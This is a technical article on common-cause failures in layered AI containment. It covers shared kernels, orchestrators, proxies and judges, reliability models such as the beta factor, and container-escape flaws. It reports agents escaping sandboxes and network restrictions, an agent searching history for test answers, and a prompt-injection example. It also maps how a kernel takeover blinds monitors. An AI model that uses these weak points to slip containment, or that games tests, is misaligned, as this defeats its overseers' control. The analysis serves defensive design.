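# Common-mode failures across layered AI containment and monitoring defenses

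## The layers around an AI agent and what they run on

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach and do, so that a mistake, an attack or a bad goal causes little harm. Developers usually combine several defenses, or layers. They check code before it runs, restrict what it can access while it runs, filter the model's output, and watch for signs of trouble. Each layer should stop or reveal harm even when the others fail. But the layers usually run on the same computers, send traffic through the same network services and are controlled by the same management software. A fault in something they share can disable several of them together, which engineers loosely call a common-mode failure. The question for AI agents is whether a single exploit, meaning a working method of abusing a software flaw, could defeat every layer at once.

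In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs got past their network restrictions through a package service that separate runs shared, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities.

### An agent that runs code

An AI agent is a large language model inside a program that acts on the text the model produces. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic AI as a system with persistent objectives that perceives its environment, plans over several steps and acts through tools. In practice, the program gives the model a goal and then repeats a loop in which the model picks a tool and its arguments, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. An agent asked to repair a failing test will read the project's files, write a script,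 run it, read the error message and try again.

The agent chooses its actions as it goes, so nobody can review them in advance as they would review an ordinary program. Tool output can also change what the agent does next. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives the example of a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker plants a log entry that instructs any agent reading it to shut down a shop's checkout service. Agents can also cause problems without an attacker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that Claude has escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to finish a task, and has searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

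### Four kinds of layer

Any defense has to receive information, reach a verdict on it, and have that verdict carried out. These steps often happen in different places, so a layer can depend on systems that its designers never thought of as part of it.

Verification compares a piece of code, a software package or a proposed command with a set of rules before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approved harmless commands using static analysis, which examines a command's text without running it, and asked the user to approve most others. On a cluster of servers, verification may also check a software package's cryptographic signature or refuse an agent's request to delete a running service. The checker often cannot block code itself. It returns an answer, and the software that would launch the code holds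 back if the check fails.

An execution constraint limits what code can do while it runs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes permissions, which determine whether an action runs, from isolation, which restricts what the action can access once it does. Fixed rules determine whether an attempted operation, such as opening a file or a network connection, is allowed, and the operating system typically blocks a forbidden one by returning an error. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running agents, describes a Linux mechanism of this kind called Landlock. A program that tries to read a forbidden key file gets an error, and even the system's most privileged account cannot loosen the rules afterward. Limits like these work only if they cover every route. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that protection is incomplete if an agent's tools can reach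 an unrestricted command line or an unfiltered channel.

An output filter checks what the model produces, whether a reply to a person or a request to use a tool. It can use rules or a second model to do this. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks the arguments of each request as well as the tool's name. The arguments matter because changing the number of running copies of a service is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. The gateway does not forward requests that the policy forbids.

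A runtime monitor watches actions, and sometimes the model's written reasoning, as they accumulate, so it can catch a pattern that no single step reveals. Some monitors attach to the operating system and observe which files a process opens. Tetragon, an open-source tool that Podala Narasimha includes, can kill a process that tries to open a credential file. Other monitors read logs and raise an alarm. Someone then has to stop the agent, typically by revoking its credentials, cutting its network access and shutting down its container.

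### The machinery underneath

All of these layers are software and need a computer to run. The processor, at the bottom, executes instructions and helps keep one program from reading another's memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits above the processor and controls memory, files, processes and network access. A program requests any of these from the kernel by making a system call.

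A container is a group of processes that the kernel keeps apart from the rest. The group has its own view of the files, running processes and network, but its system calls go to the same kernel that runs the host machine. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that a flaw in that kernel could therefore let code escape. The tool gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls in its own intermediate program.

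A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host and other virtual machines. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent a small virtual machine instead of an ordinary container. This isolates the agent more strongly, but according to the deployment guide, virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the code that imitates hardware devices.

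How well a rule holds also depends on where it operates. The virtual machine that Anthropic built for Cowork, its desktop assistant, has six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside the virtual machine's own kernel and would still work if an agent gained full administrative control inside the machine. The other four rely on that kernel, which the agent would then control. The isolation also limits monitoring. Anthropic reports that corporate security teams asked why their detection software, which runs on the host, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

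A contained agent's network traffic often leaves through an egress proxy, a service outside the sandbox that forwards requests to permitted destinations and refuses the rest. The proxy can also add keys to outgoing requests, so that the agent never holds them, and log everything that passes. When traffic is encrypted, the proxy has to rely on the destination name that the sender supplies, unless it decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again.

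When there are many containers, an orchestrator such as Kubernetes assigns them to machines, starts and stops them, and connects them. Credentials, such as keys and tokens, prove to each service which program or person is making a request. Logs record what happened, for monitors to check at the time and investigators to review afterward.

### The trusted computing base

Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a protection to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. It excludes the agent's own model. Podala Narasimha includes the orchestrator's control plane, each machine's kernel and container software, the policy engines, the gateway and the service that vouches for identities.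 The same paper lists flaws in isolation software and policy engines among the remaining risks because these components join the trusted computing base, so adding a layer also adds code that must behave correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can belong to the base. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) keeps models and classifiers outside the base and lets only deterministic components enforce policy, but it concedes that some policy decisions, such as whether data is sensitive, may depend on a classifier's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a model as the reference monitor because no formal specification exists of what such a monitor should allow, so nobody can prove that it will apply the policy consistently. Developers still use models as filters and monitors, and a model used this way is part of the base for the protection it provides,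 even if the architecture diagram places it outside.

Each layer has its own trusted computing base, and a component is shared if it belongs to the bases of two or more layers. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case, the supervisor program that many agent systems rely on to enforce file and network rules, handle credentials and write logs. These controls are only as strong as the isolation between the supervisor and the agent, because an agent that takes over the supervisor can bypass the rules and alter the logs of what it did.

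### An example stack

A simple arrangement makes the dependencies visible. Suppose that a company runs a coding agent on one physical server, the host. The agent works in a container and submits each script it writes as a job, which runs in a container with the same restrictions. The agent's model runs at an outside provider. Kubernetes is the orchestrator, and its control plane, the part that accepts requests and issues orders, runs on a second machine. One egress proxy on the host carries all outbound traffic, decrypts it for inspection and holds the key to the provider's service. The company has four layers of defense:

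- Verification: the orchestrator sends every job request to a checker on the host, which confirms the signature on the software package and runs static analysis on the script. If the job fails the check, the orchestrator does not start it.
- Execution constraint: the orchestrator supplies a profile of permitted files and system calls, and the host's kernel applies it. The kernel lets network traffic go only to the proxy, which refuses any destination that is not on its list.
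- Output filter: the proxy hands each reply from the agent's model to a filter on the host before the agent receives it. The filter consults an LLM judge, a language model that rates whether another model's output is acceptable, and the proxy withholds any reply that the judge rejects.
- Runtime monitor: a program on the host reads kernel events and the proxy's log, sends suspicious sequences to the same LLM judge, and uses an orchestrator token to stop a job.

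In the table below, I marks a component that a layer needs for its input, V one it needs for its verdict, and E one it needs for enforcement.

| Layer | Processor and kernel | Orchestrator | Egress proxy | Credentials | LLM judge | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | I, V, E | I, V, E | – | V | – | – |
| Execution constraint | I, V, E | V | I, V, E | – | – | – |
| Output filter | I, V, E | V | I, V, E | V | V | – |
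| Runtime monitor | I, V, E | V, E | I, V | V, E | V | I |

The orchestrator starts and configures the checker, the filter and the monitor, so none of them can produce a verdict without it. The execution constraint needs the proxy only for its network rule. The credentials entries refer to the signing key for verification, the provider's key for the two layers that use the LLM judge, and the monitor's orchestrator token.

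Every layer depends on the host's processor and kernel, because they all run on that machine. Every layer also depends on the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator's control plane runs elsewhere. Three layers need the proxy. The filter and the monitor use the same model to judge the agent's behavior, so they are less independent than they appear.

A mark in the table shows dependence, but the harm varies with how the component fails. If the proxy crashes, the agent loses its network access and its model, and work stops. If an attacker takes over the proxy, traffic can keep flowing while the filter and the monitor receive false information about it. Podala Narasimha's sample admission policy handles crashes with a setting that rejects requests whenever the policy cannot run, but this setting does not protect against a component that runs and returns wrong results.

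Many real deployments have better separation than this one. Running each job in its own virtual machine, for example, would put a second kernel between the agent and the host's kernel. But if the company rented its server from a cloud provider, everything would probably run on a hypervisor, and the table would need another full column.

### Why engineers stack layers

Engineers use several layers because no single layer catches everything. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. An automatic classifier that can replace those prompts catches roughly 83 percent of overeager actions before they execute. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

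Layers also work from different information. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Since the instruction came from the user, the defenses built around the model had nothing unusual to detect. A network rule would have blocked the transfer no matter who asked for it.

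The usual picture of this strategy comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a paper on accidents in medicine. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up and let a hazard through. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the same diagram for AI safeguards to argue that current techniques all have flaws but layering them can offer much stronger protection.

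The Swiss cheese model is reassuring only if the holes have no common reason to line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and traces the case for layering to the assumption that layers fail independently, so that their miss rates multiply. Besides mistakes by frontline operators, Reason describes latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system and that can lie dormant for years. Running every layer on one kernel builds in such a weakness, because a serious flaw in the kernel would put a hole in the same place in every slice. Reason's example of Chernobyl, where the operators switched off successive safety systems, also fits a single cause better than a chance alignment.

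Defense layers can be independent against one attack but not another. In Podala Narasimha's analysis, the planted log entry must get past three independent enforcement points to do harm. That claim is reasonable for an attacker who can only supply text, although the paper supports it with a walkthrough of the design and reports no measurements. The three points might not be independent against an attacker who controlled the orchestrator's control plane, which the paper's threat model treats as trusted. Red Hat's framework has a similar tension. Each of its six layers is designed as if the one above has already failed, yet the company's selling point is that a single platform combines all six.

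*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority so that one corrupted part does not defeat them all. The filter and the monitor in the example stack only partly meet this standard. The monitor receives kernel events that the filter does not, and it stops jobs through the orchestrator, while the filter acts through the proxy. But both get traffic data from that proxy, and both use the same judge, so an action that the judge wrongly classifies as safe gets past both.

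## Common-cause failure: definitions and arithmetic

A common-cause failure is one in which two or more layers fail within a short time from one shared cause. One example is a wrong verdict from the judge that the filter and the monitor share. Nuclear engineers have studied such failures for half a century because a reactor's backup systems are rarely needed but must not all be broken when they are. Their methods give a rough estimate of how much protection a stack of layers provides when the layers share a possible cause of failure.

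### What counts as a common-cause failure

Engineers have never settled on one definition of common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen compare several in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The nuclear industry defines it as two or more components being in a failed state at once, or within a short interval, as the direct result of a shared cause. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, counts only cases in which the whole system fails. If the judge approves a harmful action and both layers that rely on it fail, but the sandbox blocks the action, that is a common-cause failure under the nuclear definition but not under the IEC one. The nuclear definition suits AI containment better because it counts near misses like this one, which are warnings.

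The layers do not have to fail at the same moment. If a bad update crashes the monitor on Monday and the filter on Tuesday, and nobody notices, both are down when the agent misbehaves on Wednesday.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a bad update. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that fault, such as shared software, location, maintenance staff or written procedures. Engineers can prevent the joint failure by removing either one.

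Several neighboring terms are easy to confuse with this one:

- A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the components also fail in the same way. Rubel (1976), in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, a review of reactor experience from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists three emergency generators that all failed to take up their load because cold had made their speed governors sluggish. A kernel takeover that blinds a monitor and unlocks a sandbox is a common-cause failure, but the two layers fail in different ways.
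- In a cascading failure, one component's failure brings down the next. If two proxies share the traffic and one crashes, the other may collapse under the doubled load. A strict definition from 1980, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, excludes cascades because each failure must come directly from the shared cause.
- A single point of failure is a feature of a design, namely a component whose failure is enough to defeat the whole function. In one of Rubel's cases, a hidden circuit path meant that one failed component could stop all of a reactor's control rods from dropping. A separate shutdown system worked.
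- A statistical correlation is only a pattern in the records. Two unrelated companies' filters may both miss more attacks on weekdays because more attacks arrive then, although no single fault affects both filters.

These categories overlap. A kernel that every layer needs is a single point of failure for the stack, and its failure would cause a common-cause failure of the layers. A judge that only two of the four layers use can cause a common-cause failure without being a single point of failure.

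### The fire at Browns Ferry

The best-known example happened on March 22, 1975, at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant near Decatur, Alabama. Workers had opened a sealed hole in a wall to run extra cables from the cable spreading room into the Unit 1 reactor building. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bulletin *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), they were using a candle to check a temporary seal for air leaks. The flame ignited the polyurethane foam seal, and the fire spread along the cables.

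Thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's. Operators improvised other ways to keep the reactors safe, and firefighters put out the flames only after they used water hoses. According to What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire*, the water would have dropped below the top of the core in about another hour.

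The plant's backup cooling systems were not independent of the systems they backed up. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, points out that the fire damaged the power and control cables of safety systems along with those of their backups. A second pump is little help if its cable burns in the same room as the first pump's cable. The candle and the flammable seal were the root cause, and the shared cable route was the coupling factor. A special review group set up by the NRC published its lessons in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), and new fire-protection rules followed.

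Rubel used the cable fire to show how hard such events are to predict. He split the probability of a common-mode failure into three factors and gave a range for each in the case of the fire: the chance that a weakness exists (0.001 to 0.1), the chance that nobody finds and removes it in time (0.1 to 0.5), and the chance that a real emergency triggers it (0.0001 to 0.5). Their product runs from one in a hundred million to one in forty, a range so wide that it gives an engineer almost no guidance. Rubel described the figures as his own cursory estimates.

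The idea was older than the fire. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, credit the first article on the subject to an engineer named Epler, who seriously doubted the usefulness of reliability calculations that considered only random failures. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the risks of accidents at American nuclear plants, gave common-mode failures their own appendix in October 1975, seven months after the fire. It used "common mode" in a looser sense that has survived, for any set of failures with a single initiating cause.

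### Joint failure with and without independence

For an AI stack, the quantity of interest is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer misses. Take two layers, A and B. The probability that both miss is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the probability that B misses a case that A has already missed. If the layers are independent, A's miss reveals nothing about B, so P(B given A) is simply P(B), and the two miss rates multiply. The same reasoning extends to any number of layers. Four independent layers that each miss 5 percent of harmful cases would all miss 0.05⁴, or 0.00000625. That is about six cases in a million.

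When layers do not fail independently, the product of their miss rates can be far lower than the true joint miss rate. The joint rate still cannot exceed the smallest single miss rate in the stack, because a case gets past the whole stack only if it gets past every layer. It reaches that limit when every case that gets past the best layer also gets past the rest. If four layers each miss 5 percent of cases, the limit is 5 percent, and in that worst case the last three layers catch nothing that the first one missed. If the layers miss 20, 10, 5 and 1 percent, the joint miss rate is 0.001 percent under independence, and the upper limit is 1 percent, a thousand times higher.

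The joint rate could fall below the product, even to zero, if designers built B to catch what A tends to miss. Rausand and Lundteigen call this negative dependence. Common-cause failures are a form of positive dependence, in which one failure makes the other more likely.

The Reactor Safety Study had little data on where the true probability of joint failure lay between the upper and lower figures, so it usually took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For four layers at 5 percent, this gives about 0.00056. Samanta and Mitra report that later reviewers thought the choice arbitrary, and note that the method increasingly underestimates joint failure as the lower figure shrinks. Adding a fifth layer reduces the geometric mean to 0.000125, less than a quarter of the figure for four, even though nobody has shown that the fifth layer is free of the faults that affect the others.

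### The beta-factor model

In 1975 K. N. Fleming proposed a different approach while assessing the risks of gas-cooled reactors. He divided a component's failures into those with a separate cause and those whose cause also makes its redundant partners fail. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of failures in the second group. Rausand and Lundteigen describe this model as perhaps the most common approach across industries.

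Suppose that each of n layers fails with probability Q. The shared part of that probability is βQ and the separate part is (1 − β)Q. The model makes the simplifying assumption that a shared failure takes out every layer. All n layers can then fail in two ways. Either the shared cause strikes, with probability βQ, or each layer fails separately, with probability ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

joint failure ≈ ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ.

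The sum is approximate because it counts twice the very rare cases in which both things happen.

If Q is 0.05 and β is 0.02, one failure in fifty has a shared cause. For four layers, the separate term is 0.049⁴, or about 0.0000058, and the shared term is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. The total is about 0.001006, about 160 times the figure for independent layers. In a million harmful cases, about a thousand would get through instead of about six.

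| Layers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with β = 0.02 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0034 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.00112 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.001006 | 161 |
| 5 | 0.00000031 | 0.0010003 | 3,200 |

A fifth layer would cut the joint failure rate twentyfold if the layers were independent, but it cuts the rate by only about half a percent in the beta-factor model. Adding more layers cannot bring the rate below 0.001, because the shared term does not depend on the number of layers.

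Even a tiny β matters when there are many layers. With four layers that each have a 5 percent failure rate, a β of 0.000125, or one shared failure in 8,000, is enough to double the joint failure rate. Claiming the full benefit of four independent layers is therefore a very strong claim about how rarely the layers fail from a shared cause.

Halving Q halves the shared term, as does halving β, so improving the individual layers is as good as separating them only if shared failures become rarer along with the others. Samanta and Mitra, using a different model of maintenance errors, likewise found that reducing individual failures was often more worthwhile. But Edwards and Watson, whom they cite, saw little justification for tying shared failures to the others in one ratio. In AI containment, a developer who retrains a classifier may halve its miss rate without making a serious flaw in the kernel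 under it any less likely. β then rises as Q falls, and the shared term does not change.

### Failures that reach only some of the layers

Fleming's model assumes that a shared cause disables every component. Real shared causes often disable only some, such as two of four, so the model can be too pessimistic. Its term for shared failures is also the same whether a system needs one working component out of three or two out of three, though the second system is easier to defeat.

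The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. In a group of four, β is the probability that a component's failure has a cause shared with at least one other component. γ is the probability that a failure shared by at least two components also affects a third, and δ is the probability that it then affects the fourth. The shared term for the loss of all four becomes βγδQ. If γ and δ are both 0.5, the shared term in the example falls from 0.001 to 0.00025, which is still 40 times the figure for independent layers.

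Rausand and Lundteigen describe a related Norwegian method, PDS, that multiplies the shared term by a correction factor. When any one working component is enough, the factor is 0.3 for a group of four and 0.2 for a group of five. In the example, these factors give joint failure rates of about 0.0003 and 0.0002. A fifth layer therefore removes about a third of the remaining failures, whereas it would remove 95 percent if the layers failed independently. The factors come from expert judgment about industrial equipment, so they indicate the general pattern better than the size of the effect in an AI stack.

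Another way to model partial failures is to assume that shocks arrive at random and give each component the same chance of failing. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example with three components, where the system works as long as any one of them does. Shocks arrive once per 100,000 hours on average and disable each component with probability 0.2, so only 0.8 percent of shocks disable all three. Each component also fails independently once per 200,000 hours on average, and engineers test the system once a year. Shocks that disable all three components still account for about 94 percent of the system's unavailability.

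The alpha-factor model starts from the failure events that engineers record. The first alpha is the fraction of events in a group that involved exactly one component, the second is the fraction that involved exactly two, and so on. If a plant's records for groups of four valves contain 100 failure events, of which 95 involved one valve, three involved two, one involved three and one involved all four, the alphas are 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Those events add up to 108 valve failures, of which 13 happened in events that involved more than one valve, including four in the event that disabled the whole group. The beta-factor model would use 13/108, or 12 percent, as the fraction of failures that disable the whole group, although the recorded fraction is only 4/108, or under 4 percent.

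### Where the numbers come from

Counting valves this way requires many records. NRC rules require American plants to report certain failures, and according to NRC guidance, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search these and other equipment records for common-cause events and code them into a database. An international project has pooled similar data since 1994. O'Connor and Mosleh explain in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* that the alpha-factor model combines ratios from such collections with the failure rates of the equipment under study, so an analyst can estimate shared failures even at a plant that has never had one. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the NRC's standard plant risk models use the alpha-factor model.

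Choosing which components to count as a group still takes judgment, and later NRC guidance warns that uncertainty about this choice can exaggerate the common-cause risk. Researchers are also still revising the method. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a version that accounts for the cause of each failure instead of averaging over all causes.

When records are too sparse, engineers estimate β from a checklist. Humphreys's 1987 scheme rates a system on eight factors: separation, similarity, complexity, analysis, procedures, training, environmental control and environmental tests. Each factor gets a rating from a (worst) to e (best), which carries a number of points, and β is the total divided by 50,000. β ranges from 0.001 for a system rated e on every factor to 0.30 for one rated a on every factor. A system rated c throughout gets about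 0.018, close to the figure in the example above. Lowering only its separation rating to a raises β to about 0.063.

IEC 61508 offers a longer checklist of 37 questions about the measures a designer has taken. Twenty concern physical design, including five on separation and nine on diversity and redundancy. Ten concern people and procedures, four the environment, and three the analysis of past failures. Each "yes" adds points, and a higher total gives a lower β. β ranges from 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic electronics, and from 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for actuators such as valves.

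Rausand and Lundteigen report several complaints about this checklist. Even designers find some questions ambiguous, and the standard does not explain its scores. A company that improves on only one or two questions may see no change in β. The checklist also gives generous credit for diversity, which some industries avoid because mixed equipment is harder to maintain without mistakes.

Early estimates from operating experience were higher than most of these. Fleming and Raabe studied six types of reactor component and found β values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. For four layers that each fail 5 percent of the time, that range gives a joint failure rate of 0.005 to 0.01, or 800 to 1,600 times the rate for independent layers. Fleming and Raabe thought the narrow range might make β a more fundamental measure than the rate of common-cause failures itself. Apostolakis, another reliability researcher,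 rejected that conclusion.

### A shared component in a fault tree

β covers the shared causes that nobody has identified one by one. When engineers know what the shared component is, they can put it in a fault tree. This is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that would produce it. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing is enough.

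Here is a tree for the example stack, with only the host's kernel drawn as a shared component:

```
All four layers miss a harmful action
└── AND
    ├── Verification fails:          own fault (V)  OR  kernel (K)
    ├── Execution constraint fails:  own fault (E)  OR  kernel (K)
    ├── Output filter fails:         own fault (F)  OR  kernel (K)
    └── Runtime monitor fails:       own fault (M)  OR  kernel (K)
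```

K appears four times, but it is one event. If it happens, all four branches fail. The tree therefore reduces to two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. One is K alone, and the other is V, E, F and M together.

Let K have a probability of 0.001 and each layer's own fault a probability of 0.049, so that each branch fails about 5 percent of the time. The probability that all four branches fail is 0.001 + 0.049⁴, or about 0.001006. This matches the beta-factor example because K corresponds to the shared term there. Multiplying the four branch probabilities would give 0.00000625, which is too low because it treats the kernel as if each layer had its own.

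A component that only some layers share also adds to the joint failure rate. Suppose the harmful action is sending data to a forbidden address. The execution constraint, the filter and the monitor then all depend on the egress proxy, but verification does not. An attacker who controlled the proxy would still need verification to fail, so the proxy and V form a cut set of two. If the proxy has the same 0.001 probability as the kernel, this combination adds about 0.00005. That is small compared with the kernel's contribution but eight times the joint failure rate of four independent layers.

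Analysts who use both methods have to avoid counting a cause twice. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) defines common-cause failures as only those whose shared causes the analyst has not modeled explicitly. Once the tree includes the kernel, β should cover only the remaining shared causes, such as a configuration error that an engineer copies into several layers.

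Drawing a fault tree will not reveal a connection that nobody suspected. Rubel reviewed past common-mode failures and concluded that fault trees would have helped little in finding the causes of most of them. His examples included an emergency engine that overheated because pieces of fish had clogged its cooling passages, and redundant level gauges that gave false readings because they shared one reference pipe. He thought formal logic was more useful for working out how a large shock, such as extreme weather, would spread through a plant.

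### What the models assume about failures

These models describe recurring, unintentional failures. They use past failure frequencies to estimate future ones, and the usual versions assume a constant average failure rate. That is reasonable for valves and pumps. But while a fire reaches the room where both systems' cables meet only by chance, an intelligent attacker can search for a similar shared weak point in a stack of AI defenses and exploit it repeatedly.

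Wyman and Johnson observe in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that shared hardware failures are often spread out in time, which has helped plants cope with them, but that identical software in redundant systems can fail in all of them at once.

Most AI layers also fail differently from a pump that wears out. A filter may run without interruption for months and still miss a particular harmful reply, which engineers call a failure on demand. Samanta and Mitra agree with Apostolakis that the beta-factor model does not apply to such failures, because Fleming built it on rates of failure over time. The arithmetic still works if β means the fraction of a layer's misses that every other layer shares for the same reason. But the published values of β measure something else, so an AI developer has no good reason to use them.

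Developers cannot yet replace those values with their own. A nuclear plant may run the same model of valve for decades, and other plants use it too. AI developers change their models, prompts, permissions and infrastructure every few months, and no two companies have quite the same stack, so a failure at one is weak evidence about the rate at another. An estimate would also need the total number of harmful attempts, including those that every layer missed, which nobody can count from the layers' own logs. Published accounts of individual breaches describe some of the failures but do not give this total.

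Good defenses make the shortage of failure data worse. Samanta and Mitra noted that dependent failures matter only in highly reliable systems, where failures of any kind are rare. Rubel expected virtually no statistical evidence about the most serious failures unless the safety systems faced extraordinary demands. A containment stack that faces only ordinary work will likewise produce few joint failures, whatever its true β.

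## When the layers share a kernel or a processor

In the fault tree for the example stack, the host's kernel was a minimal cut set by itself, so its failure alone defeated all four layers. Published flaws, many of them from 2026, show how this can happen. Some gave an attacker complete control of the host. Others only let the attacker read its memory or change certain files, and some protections still worked.

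### How a kernel isolates a container

Linux has no single feature called a container. Software combines several kernel features to make one:

- Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network. A user namespace can also map the container's administrator account, root, to an ordinary account on the host.
- Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the group can use.
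- A system-call filter, which Linux calls seccomp, determines which requests the processes may make to the kernel.
- Access rules from modules such as SELinux and Landlock restrict what a process may do with particular files, whatever its account normally permits. Linux also splits root's powers into separate capabilities, and a container usually gets only a few.

Suppose an agent's script tries to open the file that holds the proxy's key. The script makes a system call, and the processor switches to kernel code. The kernel first applies the filter, which has to let programs open files in general. It then looks for the file in the container's view of the file system, where the key should not exist. If an administrator has put the key there by mistake, the kernel can still refuse because of the file's permissions or an access rule.

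One kernel performs all of these checks, even though they look like several defenses. An attacker who can run code inside that kernel can change the result of every check.

Host-based monitors and local network rules both depend on the host's kernel. The monitoring tool Tetragon attaches small programs to points inside the kernel and receives an event when a process reaches one of them. The kernel also compares each outgoing packet with the host's network rules. Even a monitor that only reads log files needs the kernel to supply their contents and give it processor time.

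### What each layer loses

The table shows what happens to each layer's enforcement, input and integrity if an attacker, or the agent itself, takes full control of the kernel in the example stack.

| Layer | Enforcement | Input | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Code can run on the host without a job request | The checker may receive a harmless script in place of the real one | The attacker can rewrite the checker |
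| Execution constraint | File, system-call and network rules no longer bind the attacker | The kernel may misidentify the process making a request | The attacker can edit the rules and the proxy's list of destinations |
| Output filter | The proxy can deliver replies that the judge rejected | The judge receives whatever text the attacker chooses | The attacker can rewrite the filter and copy the provider's key |
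| Runtime monitor | The host can ignore an order to stop a job | Kernel events and proxy logs may be false or missing | The attacker can disable the monitor and copy its orchestrator token |

The execution constraint fails as soon as the attacker runs code inside the kernel, because that code needs no permission. The other layers fail only when the attacker uses this control to alter the checker or suppress the monitor's events, so a careless attacker might leave the monitor working for a while.

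Records from before the takeover are still accurate and may include traces of the attack. But they survive reliably only if the host has already sent them to another machine, because the attacker can rewrite anything stored locally. In the example stack, the company would still have the orchestrator's record of job requests and the provider's record of calls to its models. The control plane could revoke the monitor's token and stop sending jobs to the host, and a technician could disconnect the machine. A monitor outside the host would keep running, although it would have less to observe.

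Keys that the attacker copied during the takeover still work after the company reinstalls the host, so it would have to replace every key that the kernel could read.

### Flaws in the software that starts containers

An attacker can also reach the host through the container runtime, the program that sets up namespaces and rules. It typically runs as root on the host, and root can usually load new code into the kernel. Docker and Kubernetes both commonly use a runtime called runc.

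Sarai (2019), a runc maintainer, announced in *CVE-2019-5736* that every version of runc had a flaw that let a malicious container overwrite the host's copy of the program and then run its own code as root. All the containers on a host depended on runc for isolation, and the machine's other layers were secure only if nobody else had root access.

The first repair made runc run from a temporary copy of itself that the container couldn't reach. According to Im's *Copy Fail* (2026), developers later replaced the copies with a read-only view of the original, which let all the containers share one version in memory. This saved memory but restored a shared component that the repair had removed.

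*Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024) describes four more flaws in core container software, found by Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk. One was in runc and three were in BuildKit, which Docker uses to build container images, the packages of files that containers start from. Each flaw could let an attacker escape a container and reach the host. The BuildKit flaws are relevant to coding agents because rules for a running container do not cover the build, which happens before the container starts. New versions of runc and BuildKit fixed the flaws.

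Three more runc flaws followed in November 2025. All three bypassed runc's limits on writing to special files through which the kernel exposes its settings, according to CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found in *AI Code Sandboxes* that Ubuntu had declined to add fixes for these flaws to its own runc package because it considered the changes too intrusive. Daytona, an agent sandbox they tested, had the fixes because its standard installation gets runc from Docker instead.

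AI hosting adds its own shared component, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers running models to the host's graphics processors as each container starts. A flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, could give a malicious container image access to the host's files. NVIDIA patched it in September 2024, but the patch was incomplete, so the company issued another in early 2025 under the number CVE-2025-23359.

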